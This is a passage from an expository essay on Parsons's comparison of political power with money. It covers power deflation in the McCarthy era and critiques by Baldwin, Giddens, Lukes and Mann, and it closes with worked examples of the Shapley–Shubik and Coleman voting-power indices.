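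Parsons held that the damage began with influence. People became less willing to trust the word of officials, scholars and leaders of private associations, and those leaders became more cautious about asking for any loyalty that might seem to rival loyalty to the government. Because influence stands above power in his hierarchy of control, the damage then spread to power. Voters and politicians rushed to withdraw support from any leader they could suspect of disloyalty. With the slogan "twenty years of treason", McCarthy extended this suspicion to the whole Democratic Party, which had held the presidency from 1933 to 1953. Voters could not safely give office to opposition leaders who might be traitors.

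Parsons saw McCarthyism as a deflationary spiral because suspicion spread to ever wider circles of people whom nobody had previously doubted, and then ended abruptly. He linked its end to the public's reaction to the televised hearings on McCarthy's dispute with the army, held between April and June 1954, and to a protest on the Senate floor by Ralph Flanders, a Republican from Vermont. Gallup found that 50% of Americans viewed McCarthy favourably in January 1954 and 34% in June. The Senate condemned him that December by 67 votes to 22. He kept his seat, but few people still feared him. A sudden change in expectations explains this better than any change in his legal powers.

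The suspicion faded more slowly than McCarthy's popularity. In November 1954, nearly five months after the hearings, Dulles dismissed John Paton Davies, one of the State Department's experts on China. Loyalty investigations went on for years. Parsons had a personal reason to see McCarthyism as a kind of panic, since the FBI had investigated him in the early 1950s.

Some people also seem to have gained power. McCarthy himself became far more powerful for four years, and congressional investigators could ruin careers. The Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1952, though an unpopular war and a popular general would have helped them anyway. Someone who believes the total amount of power is fixed could describe much of this as power moving from Democrats and officials to Republicans and investigators. The dismissal of the China experts fits Parsons's account better, because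 the government lost people who could have helped it act effectively in Asia, and McCarthy's supporters did not acquire their knowledge.

The paper does not survey evidence, and its account of the McCarthy episode illustrates the theory without testing it. Parsons told the story in a few paragraphs and did not compare it with earlier scares or with crises in other countries. He also did not measure what the army, the State Department or any private association could get done before, during and after the episode.

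Parsons also asked what could keep political credit under control. He thought the sovereign state could do for power what central banks and government finance do for money, because it stands above the other organizations in a society and can limit what they claim from their members. He thought Weber had contrasted the extraordinary authority of an inspired leader too sharply with the routine authority of an official, because leaders can also create power in a regulated way under the law. But when people doubt the state itself, no higher body can do this for it, and Parsons named no substitute.

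### The slide towards force

Parsons took the idea of deflation further in "Some Reflections on the Place of Force in Social Process" (1964), an essay for a collection on internal war. When people stop trusting banks, they want cash, and when they stop trusting cash, they want gold. Similarly, when people stop obeying a government on trust, its leaders rely less on their general standing and more on specific threats, until they are left with physical force.

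According to passages that Baldwin quotes, Parsons thought the value of money could be explained either by the gold that backs it, an answer that "does not tell quite the whole story", or by people's confidence in the economy's productivity. He thought the question of whether force is the basis of power was ambiguous in the same way. Deflation makes a government's reserve of force more important.

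The reserve of force is never large enough to back every order. Suppose the city responds to its landlords by hiring more contractors and bailiffs, so that it can enforce 150 of its 2,000 orders instead of 50. If bailiffs break down doors, some landlords who had been waiting for proof may decide that the department is a bully and stop cooperating. The city then needs more force to secure fewer repairs, which further weakens its claim to be acting on the residents' behalf. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson later used the idea of power deflation to explain revolutions.

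When a bank pays out gold, the depositor gains what the bank loses. Force, the reserve behind power, is not transferred in this way when it is used. A housing department that forces one landlord to mend his stairs can force another next year, and neither landlord gains any ability to use force. If landlords stop obeying, the department loses power that nobody else gains. This makes the claim that power can vanish more plausible than the banking comparison alone would. But it also makes the reserve harder to use. A bank that displays its gold will probably reassure its customers, whereas a government that puts soldiers on the streets may either restore confidence or convince everyone that it has lost control.

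Part of the decline is a matter of definition, as with the soldiers who collected the city's tax at gunpoint. To establish that a government had really lost power, Parsons would have to show that it now collected less or had to give up other things to collect the same amount.

### Inflation and deflation beyond power

Parsons and his colleagues soon applied these ideas to the other media. In the 1963 paper on influence, Parsons suggested that voluntary associations work like banks for influence. Members lend an association their reputations, and its leaders use this combined standing to speak on matters that the members have not individually considered.

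In the 1968 paper on value commitments, Parsons described inflation as people taking on more commitments, or more serious ones, than they can plausibly put into practice. Deflation occurs when others no longer trust people to interpret their commitments for themselves. Parsons associated deflation with moral absolutism. A university department would be inflating its commitments if it declared that its research will end poverty, heal racial divisions and bring world peace. If critics then demand that every lecturer prove the moral value of every study, they are deflating those commitments and may leave little room for the research.

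Parsons and the sociologist Gerald Platt applied the ideas of inflation and deflation to the student revolts of the 1960s in *The American University* (1973). Rainer Baum, another sociologist of this school, generalized them in "On Societal Media Dynamics", a 1976 essay for a volume in Parsons's honour. He treated both as disturbances that could affect money, power, influence and value commitments.

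These extensions made the theory more consistent but added more things that nobody knew how to count. Members of this school usually had to recognize inflated influence or deflated commitments by their apparent effects. Victor Lidz, a sociologist of the same school, considered the theory of media one of the major innovations of Parsons's later work. According to Giordano, Lidz nevertheless attributed its neglect partly to its scant empirical support and extreme technicality.

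## The objection that power is a relation and not a currency

Parsons admitted that power has no unit like the pound, but he thought the comparison with money could do without one. Baldwin's 1971 article makes the fullest case that the analogy fails as an analogy. Deutsch had thought Parsons had perhaps opened the way to the deepest rethinking of power since Hobbes and Locke, and the political scientist William Mitchell had credited him with one of the most revolutionary changes in recent political science. Baldwin doubted that the analogy was revolutionary, though he allowed that it might bring a smaller change.

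### Power and purchasing power

Baldwin used a definition associated with the political scientist Robert Dahl, in which A has power over B if A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense is a relation between people, so nobody can store it or pass it to a third party.

In *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), Baldwin applied this definition to a customer who wants a loaf of bread. She could point a gun at the baker, beg him on her knees or offer him a million dollars. Normally she pays the price on the tag. If any of these works, the baker gives up a loaf he would otherwise have kept, so an ordinary purchase is also an exercise of power. Baldwin called this purchasing power.

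Money is only one means of exercising power. A customer with an honest face, or one a baker knows, may get a loaf on credit. Money also fails in some places and for some goods. An American quarter does not work in a French vending machine, and hardly anyone can buy an atomic bomb at any price. Baldwin therefore classed money as a *power resource*, something that, like an army, helps its owner get results.

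If this objection is right, Parsons matched the wrong things. The economic counterpart of political power is purchasing power, and the counterpart of money would be whatever people use to exercise political power. In the tax office example, the city's power lies in Clara paying because the office told her to, and the bill, the court and the bailiffs are resources for exercising that power.

Distinguishing resources from the relation helps explain how power can be lost. In Baldwin's terms, when landlords stopped trusting the buildings department, it kept its resources, but most of the relation disappeared. This explanation doesn't require treating power as a currency.

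Parsons anticipated the conflict, complaining that Dahl's definition made it logically impossible to treat power as one specific mechanism among several, and Baldwin agreed that it did. If bribes, sermons and tax bills all count as power, there is no separate thing called power to compare with money. Baldwin pointed to a partial consensus among political scientists in favour of treating power as a relation. That is a good reason for Parsons to have chosen another word, but it doesn't show that nothing fits his description, because people respond differently to a bill they accept as binding than to a bribe.

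James Coleman, an American sociologist, had raised a similar point in 1963, in a comment on Parsons's paper about influence. According to Baldwin, Coleman at first objected that "influence" refers to an effect, while "money" refers to a medium for producing effects. He dropped the objection after reading the paper several times, without explaining why, and came to think that the theory of money was closer than any other to a theory of influence. Parsons replied in the same issue and did not concede the point. Three years later he still described power as "a generalized symbolic medium which circulates much like money".

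### Whether power comes before the law

The French sociologist François Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, also thought that power was a relation. In his view, money is an instrument that people use in many kinds of dealings, whereas power sets up a relation of superior to subordinate. Parsons had conceded that power is hierarchical, but he treated hierarchy as a special feature of the medium, while Chazel thought it was what power consists of.

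Chazel also denied that power is symbolic or necessarily legitimate. He described it as a concrete capacity, based on mastery of force, that exists before the law recognizes it. Suppose the soldiers who collected £900 from each household at gunpoint stay in the city and open an office, and after ten years most householders pay by post and think it proper. Chazel can say that the army had power from the first day and acquired legal recognition later. Parsons has to say that the army gained power at some point during those ten years, though it would be hard to identify when.

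Chazel therefore explains the order of events in conquest more naturally, but he explains the landlords' behavior less well. The buildings department could enforce 50 orders a year both when nearly everyone obeyed and when nearly everyone waited for a court order, so its mastery of force had not changed. One could reply that its threats had stopped being credible, but credibility depends on what landlords expect, which is close to what Parsons wanted to study.

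Chazel (1989), in *Théorie économique et sociologie*, was milder a quarter of a century later. He granted that comparing money with power could suggest useful questions, but thought Parsons took the comparison too far.

### Politics as an economy without money

In his most damaging argument, Baldwin explained why power's lack of a standard of value is a difficulty for the analogy with money. The political scientist George Catlin, who compared politics with economics at length in 1927, had already called this lack the "supreme difficulty" for a science of politics.

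In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good has a price in terms of every other, which makes about 125 billion exchange rates. People who want to trade will eventually pick one good, such as rice or beads, and state the value of everything else in it. Only then can they use something as a general means of payment, because a seller has to know how much of it to ask for. The means of payment can be a different good from this standard, but people must be able to measure its value by the standard.

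A medium of exchange requires a measure of value. Anyone who says that power is like money except that it lacks a unit is therefore comparing politics to an economy that has not yet invented money.

Parsons called power parallel to money both as a medium and as a measure, but a few pages later he called its lack of a linear scale a "crucial difference", which he traced to hierarchy. Baldwin thought the cause was simply that people have never agreed how many votes a regiment is worth, although anyone can count soldiers, votes and official badges as easily as pigs or dollars. He speculated that prehistoric people agreed on physical strength as a measure of political power before they had any common measure of wealth.

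The dispute over barter follows from this. Parsons and Deutsch treated a vote given for a playground as barter and general support given for general leadership as a monetary exchange. Economists, however, call any direct exchange of goods barter, however specific the goods are. Baldwin's example was a truckload of assorted fruit traded for a boatload of miscellaneous goods, which is still barter. On this view, Clara's general support for the mayor becomes money only if the mayor can pass it on to someone who accepts it because others will accept it in turn.

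In *Sobre el Concepto de Influencia*, the Spanish translation of his influence paper, Parsons wrote that the most elementary rule of money is that anyone who urges others to accept it must be ready to accept it from them. Without that rule, money would be a way of getting something for nothing. A well-run city meets a version of this rule, since the tax director who demands obedience from Clara must herself obey the court that hears Clara's appeal. Obligations therefore run in a circle, but Clara's claim on the court has no particular quantity, and she cannot transfer it to her neighbour.

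A historical case in Coleman's "Political Money" (1970) shows how much this matters. In Lancashire in the late eighteenth century, manufacturers paid their workers in coin but paid each other with bills of exchange, written debts that fell due some months later. A manufacturer who received a bill signed it and used it to pay someone else, and everyone who signed it also guaranteed it. Bills passed through many hands, and Lancashire firms accepted them more readily than Bank of England notes. The manufacturers seem to have trusted one another collectively more than they trusted any single banker.

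This is about as close as obligations have come to Parsons's picture. People accepted other people's duties as payment, and mutual confidence backed those duties. But every bill stated a sum in pounds, and a holder could sign it over. Coleman found no good example in early monetary systems of people systematically transferring debts and using them as legal tender without a monetary unit.

### The sheriff's badge

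Baldwin did think the symbols of legitimate power, such as titles, uniforms, official cars, votes and thrones, were faintly like money. In his example, a town representative in a western pins a sheriff's badge on John Wayne, who can then give orders that people obey. Accepting such a symbol as legitimate corresponds to accepting a banknote in a shop. A flag isn't like money in this way, because owning one gives nobody much power, but a police uniform gives even an impostor power for a while. These symbols also save trouble, as money does. For example, a uniform lets a driver tell whether the man waving his arms at a crossroads is a policeman or a drunk.

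Unlike money, the badge stays with its holder when he uses it. A shopper who pays with a £20 note no longer has it, and the shopkeeper can spend it the same afternoon. A sheriff who arrests a thief still has his badge, and the thief hasn't acquired one. The badge changes hands when the town appoints or dismisses a sheriff.

Some political resources do run out with use. Coleman's example is an official who threatens to resign unless he gets his way, which he can do only a few times. Coleman regarded this as personal power because it depends on how much others value the official himself. The powers of an office generally don't run down this way, and people who regularly obey an office may obey its next order more readily.

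### Gold and the gun

Baldwin thought Parsons's comparison of force with gold was a step backwards because it combined a common mistake about politics with a common mistake about money. Many people believe that power ultimately comes from a gun and that money ultimately gets its value from gold. Parsons had acknowledged that this account of money was incomplete, but Baldwin replied that most economists considered it wrong. Gold is valuable because people want it, and he thought it more accurate to say that dollars determined the value of gold than the reverse.

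Gold has not had one fixed role either. It stopped being legal tender in the United States in 1933, and by the time Baldwin wrote, Americans could not legally pay a debt with it. Baldwin thought Parsons and Deutsch had in mind one of the roles gold played in certain economies for a few years before the Second World War. His article appeared in August 1971, the month President Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments. The dollar lost much of its value over the following decade, but Americans kept using it.

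No state has made a similar experiment with force, so this part of the analogy no longer held on the economic side. Parsons could still observe, more modestly, that governments keep force in reserve and turn to it when other things fail. But Baldwin could not tell whether Parsons was observing that political deflation ends in force or defining it that way. If the landlords' city regained cooperation by holding an early election and never sent a bailiff, the case would count against an observation. Under a definition, the case would never have been deflation, and no evidence could count against Parsons's claim.

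### The problem that Dahl did not have

Parsons claimed that his theory solved the "zero-sum problem", and he accused Dahl, Lasswell and Lasswell's co-author, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, among others, of assuming that the total amount of power is fixed. Baldwin replied that they had not assumed this.

Baldwin's example is Robinson Crusoe. While Crusoe and Friday live on separate islands, neither has any power over the other. When Friday moves to Crusoe's island, one or both of them may gain power, and neither can lose any, since they had none. If Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, each can better control the other's movements. Baldwin saw the same pattern in the Vietnam War, where American involvement gave Washington and the Vietnamese more influence over each other's policies.

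Parsons had overlooked that these writers do not count control over one's own behaviour as political power. Friday loses some freedom when Crusoe starts giving him orders, but by their definition this loss does not cancel Crusoe's gain in power. If such control is counted as power, the total amount of power comes closer to being fixed.

Baldwin meant this as a criticism of Parsons's originality, and it succeeds, at least for the writers he had checked. (He said that he had not examined Mills.) But it also supports the larger claim that power can be lost without anyone gaining it. If the story ran backwards and Friday sailed home, both men would lose whatever power they had over each other, and nobody would gain any. So power can vanish even on the standard definition. Parsons adds a reason why it might vanish while everyone stays on the island.

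### Ten million dollars in deposits

Baldwin liked the idea of political banking but thought its supporters misunderstood how banks work. Coleman and Deutsch had written as if banks lend more money than people have deposited with them. In Baldwin's counterexample, banks must keep 20 percent of deposits in reserve. An initial deposit of $10 million lets them lend $40 million, but their deposits then grow to $50 million. No bank, he wrote, could or would let its loans exceed its deposits. By analogy, political leaders cannot lend support they do not have.

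Baldwin's totals are correct on the modern account of money creation. The banks end with $10 million in reserves and $40 million in loans, which together match the $50 million they owe depositors. But on that account he has the order of events wrong, because each loan creates its own deposit. Banks can also raise funds from shareholders and bondholders, so a bank's loans may exceed its deposits. Coleman and Deutsch were wrong about the totals, but they described how a loan begins more accurately than Baldwin did.

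On the modern account, then, a leader can commit people to something without first having their support. But a bank soon learns whether it has lent too much, because it has to settle with other banks as its borrowers spend. A mayor who promises too much may not find out until landlords refuse or an election comes, so political credit could grow well past what the city can support before anybody notices.

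### Whether politics should want a currency

Coleman regarded the lack of political money as a defect. In "Political Money" he contrasted economic institutions, which had progressed from barter to bank deposits and credit, with democratic institutions, whose basic forms go back to Greece and Rome. He wanted to find out which differences between power and money are intrinsic and which are accidental, because the accidental ones might leave room for new institutions.

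Suppose an institution made power countable by giving every city councillor 100 votes a year to spread over bills as she liked. A councillor from a district that floods could save 60 for the flood barrier, and a minority might win on the issue it cared about most. Councillors could count and store these votes, but the total would be fixed. Two parties who cared equally about every bill would be playing something close to the Colonel Blotto game, which Coleman describes in a footnote. Each player divides a force among several sites, and the larger force wins each site. Coleman called this a game of pure conflict. Making power countable would therefore bring back the fixed total that Parsons wanted to escape, although councillors who cared about different things could still both gain if each gave way on what mattered less to them.

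Baldwin doubted that anyone should want a political currency. A policeman's badge lets him direct traffic and arrest suspects, but not set his neighbour's rent or get his son into university. In a totalitarian country, membership of the ruling party might give someone power in homes, shops and streets alike. Baldwin suspected that narrow limits on what each symbol can do are an important safeguard of limited government. Most economists want full employment in the economy, but he hypothesized that constitutional government may require a society to leave much of its political capacity unused, such as the capacity of police to stop every driver every day.

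Parsons could fairly answer that the authority of each office limits how power is used, and that a mayor facing a flood needs broad support. But voters can give a mayor general support without letting her convert it into control of the courts. Parsons tended to group the generality of support with the transferability of power, and the first is much easier to defend.

Narrow powers may also limit how far a loss of trust spreads. If the police disgrace themselves, householders have no reason to ignore tax bills from another office. But if every order depends on the authority of a single party card, doubt about the party affects all of them at once. This is an inference from Baldwin's argument, and he did not test it. It suggests that the more closely power resembled money, the more a society might have to fear a run on it.

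### Inflation and deflation without a unit

The lack of a unit does not by itself rule out inflation. Money has a unit, but statisticians can measure changes in its value only by choosing a basket of goods and weighting each one. For a single office that issues one kind of order, the basket is very simple, so anyone can see that the buildings department's orders lost value when hundreds of landlords began to ignore them. This is inflation in the sense Baldwin accepted, in which each symbol of power secures less than before. His example was a town where everyone wears a police uniform. If the number of uniforms grows only as fast as the population, the power of each policeman may stay the same.

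Parsons's deflation fits this definition badly. When prices fall, each pound buys more, but in the department's worst year each order had lost far more of its value than under inflation. The department's case is closer to a collapse of credit, in which people refuse a bank's promise and insist on cash. Baldwin himself warned readers to distinguish changes in the value of money from the expansion and contraction of credit, and Parsons's idea is sounder as a claim about credit.

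The collapse can be explained without a unit of power, because it depends on how many landlords refuse, how many the city can pursue, and what each landlord expects the others to do. All of these can be counted or at least surveyed.

Baldwin also suggested that deflation could mean a shortage of symbols that people accept. Citizens may disagree about whether wealth, intelligence, strength, correct doctrine or a majority of votes gives someone the right to rule. Then no symbol of office is generally acceptable, and perhaps none ever was. Baldwin thought this might help explain why revolutions happen or why no world government exists.

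The lack of a common unit matters most when one tries to total power. Suppose the number of households paying their tax falls from 48,000 to 45,000, and the number of repairs landlords make falls from 1,000 to 800. The city can get less done on both counts, so it has lost capacity however one weighs taxes against repairs. If repairs had instead risen to 1,200, whether the city had lost capacity would depend on how many tax payments a repair is worth, and nobody has agreed on that. Coleman later devised an index of how readily a voting body can act, but it covers only formal votes. One can therefore sometimes tell whether a particular court or tax office has lost power that no one else gained. But there is no way to calculate how much power the United States had left after McCarthy's investigators learned to ruin careers and the State Department lost expertise on China.

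## The objection that the analogy hides who rules whom

Even if power had a unit, and we could show that a city had a fifth less of it than last year, sociologists who study domination would still want to know who had been giving the orders and what the people who used to obey them can do now. They suspect that someone usually benefits from a loss of power that seems to benefit nobody.

### Who decides about the staircase

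In its worst year, the buildings department lost the ability to order repairs, and no rival official gained it. But somebody still decides whether each dangerous staircase gets mended. The department used to decide, usually because a tenant had complained, and now that landlords no longer obey it, they decide for themselves. A tenant whose complaints no longer worry anyone also has less to bargain with when she negotiates her rent, so her landlord has gained some power over her there as well.

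The same reasoning applies to most authorities. Smugglers gain when customs officers stop searching ships, and employers gain when factory inspectors stop visiting. Someone who looks only for a new ruler will overlook these gains. If this argument, the best one for a fixed total of power, is right, control over a decision never vanishes but passes to whoever acts when nobody is giving orders.

The flood barrier is a harder case for this argument. If households stop paying their £40 a year and stop clearing their drains, each regains control of its own money and drains. But nobody gains control over whether the river floods the city, which the households could prevent only by acting together. A speculator who buys flooded houses cheaply can't keep the water out either. Control passes to somebody else when one person can settle the matter alone, as with a staircase, but it can disappear when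 the result depends on many people acting together.

### Giddens on whose goals they were

In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens agreed that the total amount of power is not fixed. He accepted that a group with recognized leaders can generate power, which may serve aims that most members share. But he objected that Parsons's treatment of power was at least as partisan as the one it was meant to replace. At the time, "coercion theorists" explained social order by some people's ability to constrain others, and "integration theorists" such as Parsons explained it by shared values. Giddens thought that Parsons had set most of this dispute aside without resolving it.

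Steven Lukes (2021), in *Power*, quotes the central passage, in which Giddens named two "obvious facts": official decisions often serve the interests of one section of society, and the deepest social conflicts come from struggles for power. Parsons's definition left both out, at least as facts about power. It also let him treat power as a property of a system instead of a relation between people. For Giddens, power is always exercised over somebody, so a theory that describes only the system's capacity leaves out the people subject to that power.

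Giddens also thought Parsons took collective goals for granted. Suppose the city decides to clear a poor district and build a stadium. Hotel owners paid for the campaign, their newspaper called the district a slum, and the council adopted the plan by one vote. Officials then send eviction notices. The notices are power in Parsons's sense, because they bind people, bear on a goal of the city and carry a penalty for refusal. His definition largely leaves out how the hotel owners made the stadium a goal of the city, which is the stage Giddens wanted to explain. He thought the real dispute between the two schools was about how shared values arise and how people come to keep agreeing on them.

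Disagreement over legitimacy causes a further difficulty. The American sociologist Robert Merton had warned, in a passage quoted in *Individuality and Society*, that some groups may accept power as legitimate while others do not. The families in the cleared district may regard the notices as robbery, though most of the city thinks them proper. By Parsons's definition, the same notice is then an exercise of power over a household that accepts it and coercion of a neighbor that does not. He could reply that the community as a whole must accept the obligation, but he gave no rule for how many dissenters that allows.

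Giddens's argument also suggests that power deflation may occur when people notice an existing conflict of interests. Depositors in a bank run all want their money back, and none of them wants the bank to fail, so a government guarantee can end the run without taking anything from anyone. Citizens who stop obeying may have no such shared interest. Suppose the city taxes its hill district and its river district at the same rate but spends most of the money on the hill, and the river residents stop paying when they find out. People on the hill may call this a loss of confidence in the city, but the two districts' interests conflicted before anyone stopped paying.

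The two cases differ in what people would do if they were sure everyone else would comply. Most of the landlords who waited for court orders had been willing to make repairs while others did, and would presumably do so again. Their case is a panic, and Parsons's comparison with banking fits it well. The river residents would still refuse to pay, because if they all started paying again, the city would get its revenue back and they would be worse off than before. They want a different budget, which would require the people on the hill to give something up.

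Giddens later rejected more openly the idea that the total amount of power is fixed. Read cites Giddens's 1984 book *The Constitution of Society*, in which he criticized the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz for keeping a zero-sum conception of power and described power as a means of getting things done. Read agrees but says Giddens was too general. Even a slaveowner's power "enables" a slave to do certain tasks, so Read thinks Giddens needed to say which arrangements leave people more able to choose and act, and why. One can therefore accept that the total varies and still think, as Giddens did, that Parsons left out domination.

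### What Lukes thought the definition left out

Lukes, a British political theorist whose main essay on power first appeared in 1974, went further. He thought that Parsons had redefined power in a way that supported Parsons's own theory of society, in which shared values hold people together. Under such a definition, coercion, exploitation and manipulation no longer count as forms of power, so the theory leaves them out. Parsons asked about "power to" and neglected "power over", although most people who study power want to know how some people get others to comply.

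Lukes claimed that if we kept the older meaning of power, we could still say everything Parsons wanted to say about cooperation, as well as everything he had left out. For Lukes, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. When people affect each other significantly without a conflict of interests, he called it *influence*. Parsons used that word more narrowly, for a capacity to persuade.

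But Lukes's definition also settles in advance whether everyone can gain power. If A has power only when B's interests suffer, a flood barrier that benefits every household cannot add to anybody's power. In a later introduction to the essay, Lukes called his definition a mistake. He wrote that power is a capacity that people may never need to use, that a person can be powerful by advancing the interests of others, and that domination is one kind of power. This concession removes much of his complaint about Parsons's use of the word, though Parsons still had very little to say about domination.

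The more damaging part of the essay concerns consent. Lukes distinguished three ways that landlords, for example, might prevail over tenants. They might win a council vote against a safety code. Their friends might keep the code off the council's agenda, the kind of power that Bachrach and Baratz had described. Or the tenants might have come to believe that cheap flats naturally have dangerous stairs, so that they feel no grievance and demand nothing. Lukes regarded this last way as the supreme exercise of power because it keeps conflict from starting.

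In that last city, tenants send the buildings department few complaints, landlords obey the few orders that result, and nobody questions the council's right to decide. Parsons would count the residents' acceptance as support that leaders could draw on, like deposits in a bank. Lukes would ask how the residents came to accept the council. If they learn that a neighboring city enforces a strict code and lose faith in the council, the council's power deflates, and the tenants may be better off.

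Lukes cites John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian women came to accept their subjection as natural. Under English common law a husband owned his wife's wages, and this authority was enforceable and widely defended as good for the family. From 1870 Parliament let wives keep their earnings. Husbands lost a claim to obedience, and wives could own the money and sue for it. This was a transfer of power even by Parsons's definition, because a wife could now hold other people to their obligations to her.

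The obvious objection is that anyone can explain away agreement this way. The political scientist Nelson Polsby complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to people can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him. Lukes accepted that the claim needs evidence. He said researchers must give reasons to think that people would have acted differently without the power, and must show how it stopped them. His model was the political scientist Matthew Crenson's study of why some American cities made dirty air a political issue later than others. Lukes also held that people must identify their own interests, by choosing when they are relatively free of the other party's power.

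This offers a test of legitimation that Parsons lacked. One could compare tenants' opinions before and after they learn about other cities, or in public meetings and in secret ballots. Support that persists in both conditions is closer to a voluntary deposit. If support disappears once people know more or can speak safely, their rulers were probably drawing on ignorance or fear, and calling the result a loss for everybody would be misleading.

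### Growth for the system and growth for its members

Read shares Parsons's view that the total amount of power can vary, which makes his criticisms more useful for repairing the theory. He credits Parsons with including hierarchy and coercion, but objects that Parsons described wealth as available to individuals and groups as well as to society, and never did the same for power. This leaves Parsons like an economist who can report a country's total output but can't say anything meaningful about the median household's income.

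The example of the buildings department shows what such a total leaves out. Suppose repairs rise from 1,000 a year to 1,990 because the mayor has sent most of the inspectors to the three districts that elected her. Repairs in those districts rise from 400 to 1,800, while in the rest of the city they fall from 600 to 190. Parsons would count this as an increase in power because the department gets nearly twice as much done, even though most of the city's tenants may be less able than before to secure a repair.

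Read argues that Parsons also had no way to tell a shared goal from a privileged group's goal presented as everyone's. Suppose the flood barrier protects only the 3,000 households nearest the river, where most councillors live. Those households contribute £120,000 a year towards it, and the other 47,000 contribute £1.88 million. If the mayor persuades everyone that the barrier protects the whole city, people accept the charge as legitimate and the city may enforce it. By Parsons's definition, the mayor has created as much power as she would have with a barrier that did protect the whole city. The difference might become clear when the river next rises, since Parsons expected political credit to depend on results. But residents who cannot check the results may go on paying.

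An oligarchy would fit the theory for the same reason. A small ruling family could meet every condition in the definition if its subjects accepted its goals as their own. In Read's account, citizens create power for the government and then obey its orders, an arrangement he finds closer to Hobbes than to democracy. They bind themselves, but Parsons left it unclear whether they do so to empower themselves or somebody else.

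Read finds a partial answer in the work of the political theorist Mark Haugaard. Under democratic rules, the loser of an election accepts defeat because the same rules let her compete again. Without such rules, she might remain subordinate for good. Haugaard therefore thinks a working democracy has more power in total, since defeat does not destroy the loser's capacity to act. Read adds that this holds only if losers have a real chance of winning later. If the river district has lost every budget vote for thirty years, the right to stand in the next election gives its residents little power.

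### Mann's two aspects of one relation

In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann kept both the collective power that Parsons had stressed and the distributive power that worried Parsons's critics. He argued that the two occur together in most social relations, because cooperation produces the positions from which some people rule.

People who want to achieve something together have to divide the work, and some of them end up coordinating the rest. The coordinators know what everyone is doing and can reach everyone, while the others know mainly their own part of the job. If the others come to resent the coordinators, they have to build their own organization before they can do much about it. Mann called such people "organizationally outflanked". They may comply without agreeing, because nobody else can organize an alternative. Domhoff (2012), who also draws on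 Mann, argues in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* that collective power came first in human history and distributive power much later. On the website Who Rules America, he adds that organizations can quickly turn hierarchical when they grow or face a threat from outside.

When the first states formed around 3000 BC, rulers in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere could mobilize labour and soldiers as nobody had before, so Read describes the formation of these states as Parsonian power creation. But Mann thought that ordinary people had probably lost by it. They were "constrained to accept civilization" because they could no longer leave, and each generation became more closely tied to its rulers. For Mann, the usefulness of the new organization and its exploitation of most of its members were inseparable.

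If Mann is right, the collapse of an organization usually reduces both kinds of power, and its effect on a given person depends on how much of each she lived under. Suppose a farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain with the ruler's canal and 40 without it. If the ruler takes 45 sacks and leaves her 55, she loses 15 when his rule collapses. If he takes 70 and leaves her 30, she gains 10. The harvest shrinks by 60 sacks in both cases, so someone who measured only the kingdom's output would miss the difference.

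Mann similarly distinguished a government's *despotic* power, its ability to act without consulting society, from its *infrastructural* power, its ability to carry out its decisions across the country. A dictator may be able to order anyone's arrest but unable to collect an income tax. A government can lose either kind and keep the other, so "the state lost power" is ambiguous unless we specify which kind. Parsons was mainly describing infrastructural power, while most of his critics were worried about despotic power.

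### A committee that needs everyone's vote

Voting rules are one part of politics where people have measured both kinds of power exactly. Suppose a five-member housing committee that approves repair orders by majority vote changes its rule to require all five votes. The committee can now do much less, but whether any member has gained power depends on how one measures it.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures a member's share of voting power. If members join the yes side one at a time, the *pivotal* member is the one whose arrival gives that side enough votes. A member's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal. Five members can join in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The pivotal member is the third to join under majority rule and the fifth under unanimity. Each member is third in 24 orders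 and fifth in 24 orders, so each has a share of 24/120, or 1/5, under both rules.

The index cannot show that the committee has become weaker, because the shares always add up to 1. Anyone who uses it as the only measure of power assumes from the start that the total is fixed.

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), James Coleman also measured the power of the group itself. He ignored the order of voting and counted each possible set of yes-voters once. Each of the five members may vote yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 sets, including the one in which nobody votes yes. The committee's power to act is the share of these sets that can pass an order. Under majority rule, ten sets of three, five sets of four and the full set of five can do so, which gives 16/32. Under unanimity only the full set can, which gives 1/32.

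*On the Coleman Indices of Voting Power* (Barua, Chakravarty and Roy, 2007) explains that Coleman also proposed two indices for individual members. Both start from the sets in which a member is *critical*, meaning the order passes with her vote and fails without it. Under majority rule, a member is critical when exactly two of the other four vote yes, which happens in six sets. Her *power to prevent action* is the share of winning sets that she could defeat by changing her vote, or 6/16. Under unanimity there is one winning set and she can defeat it, so her power to prevent action is 1. Her *power to initiate action* is the share of losing sets that she could turn into winning ones by joining. It falls from 6/16 under majority rule to 1/31 under unanimity.

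| Votes needed | Each member's Shapley–Shubik share | Committee's power to act | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 1/5 | 16/32 | 6/16 | 6/16 |
| 4 of 5 | 1/5 | 6/32 | 4/6 | 4/26 |
| 5 of 5 | 1/5 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/31 |

Someone who thinks of power as getting things done will say that the committee lost nearly all of its power and no member gained any, while someone who counts a veto will say that every member gained a great deal. So far they disagree only about the meaning of "power", but the five members don't all want the same things. Suppose Edith owns several blocks of flats and opposes a repair order that Farid supports, and each of them treats the other four members as equally likely to vote either way. Under majority rule, Farid needs two of the other four votes, so he gets his way in 11 of 16 cases. Edith also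 stops an order she dislikes in 11 of 16 cases. Under unanimity, Farid gets his way in 1 of 16 cases and Edith in all 16.

Edith has gained something, but Farid has lost twice as much (10 cases against 5). A member who supports half of all orders and opposes the rest used to get her way 69% of the time and now gets it 53% of the time. If all five members are like her, each has lost power even though each now has a veto. Only a member who opposes more than two-thirds of the orders does better under the new rule. If we count the veto as power, we can see who gained, but the gains still don't equal the losses.

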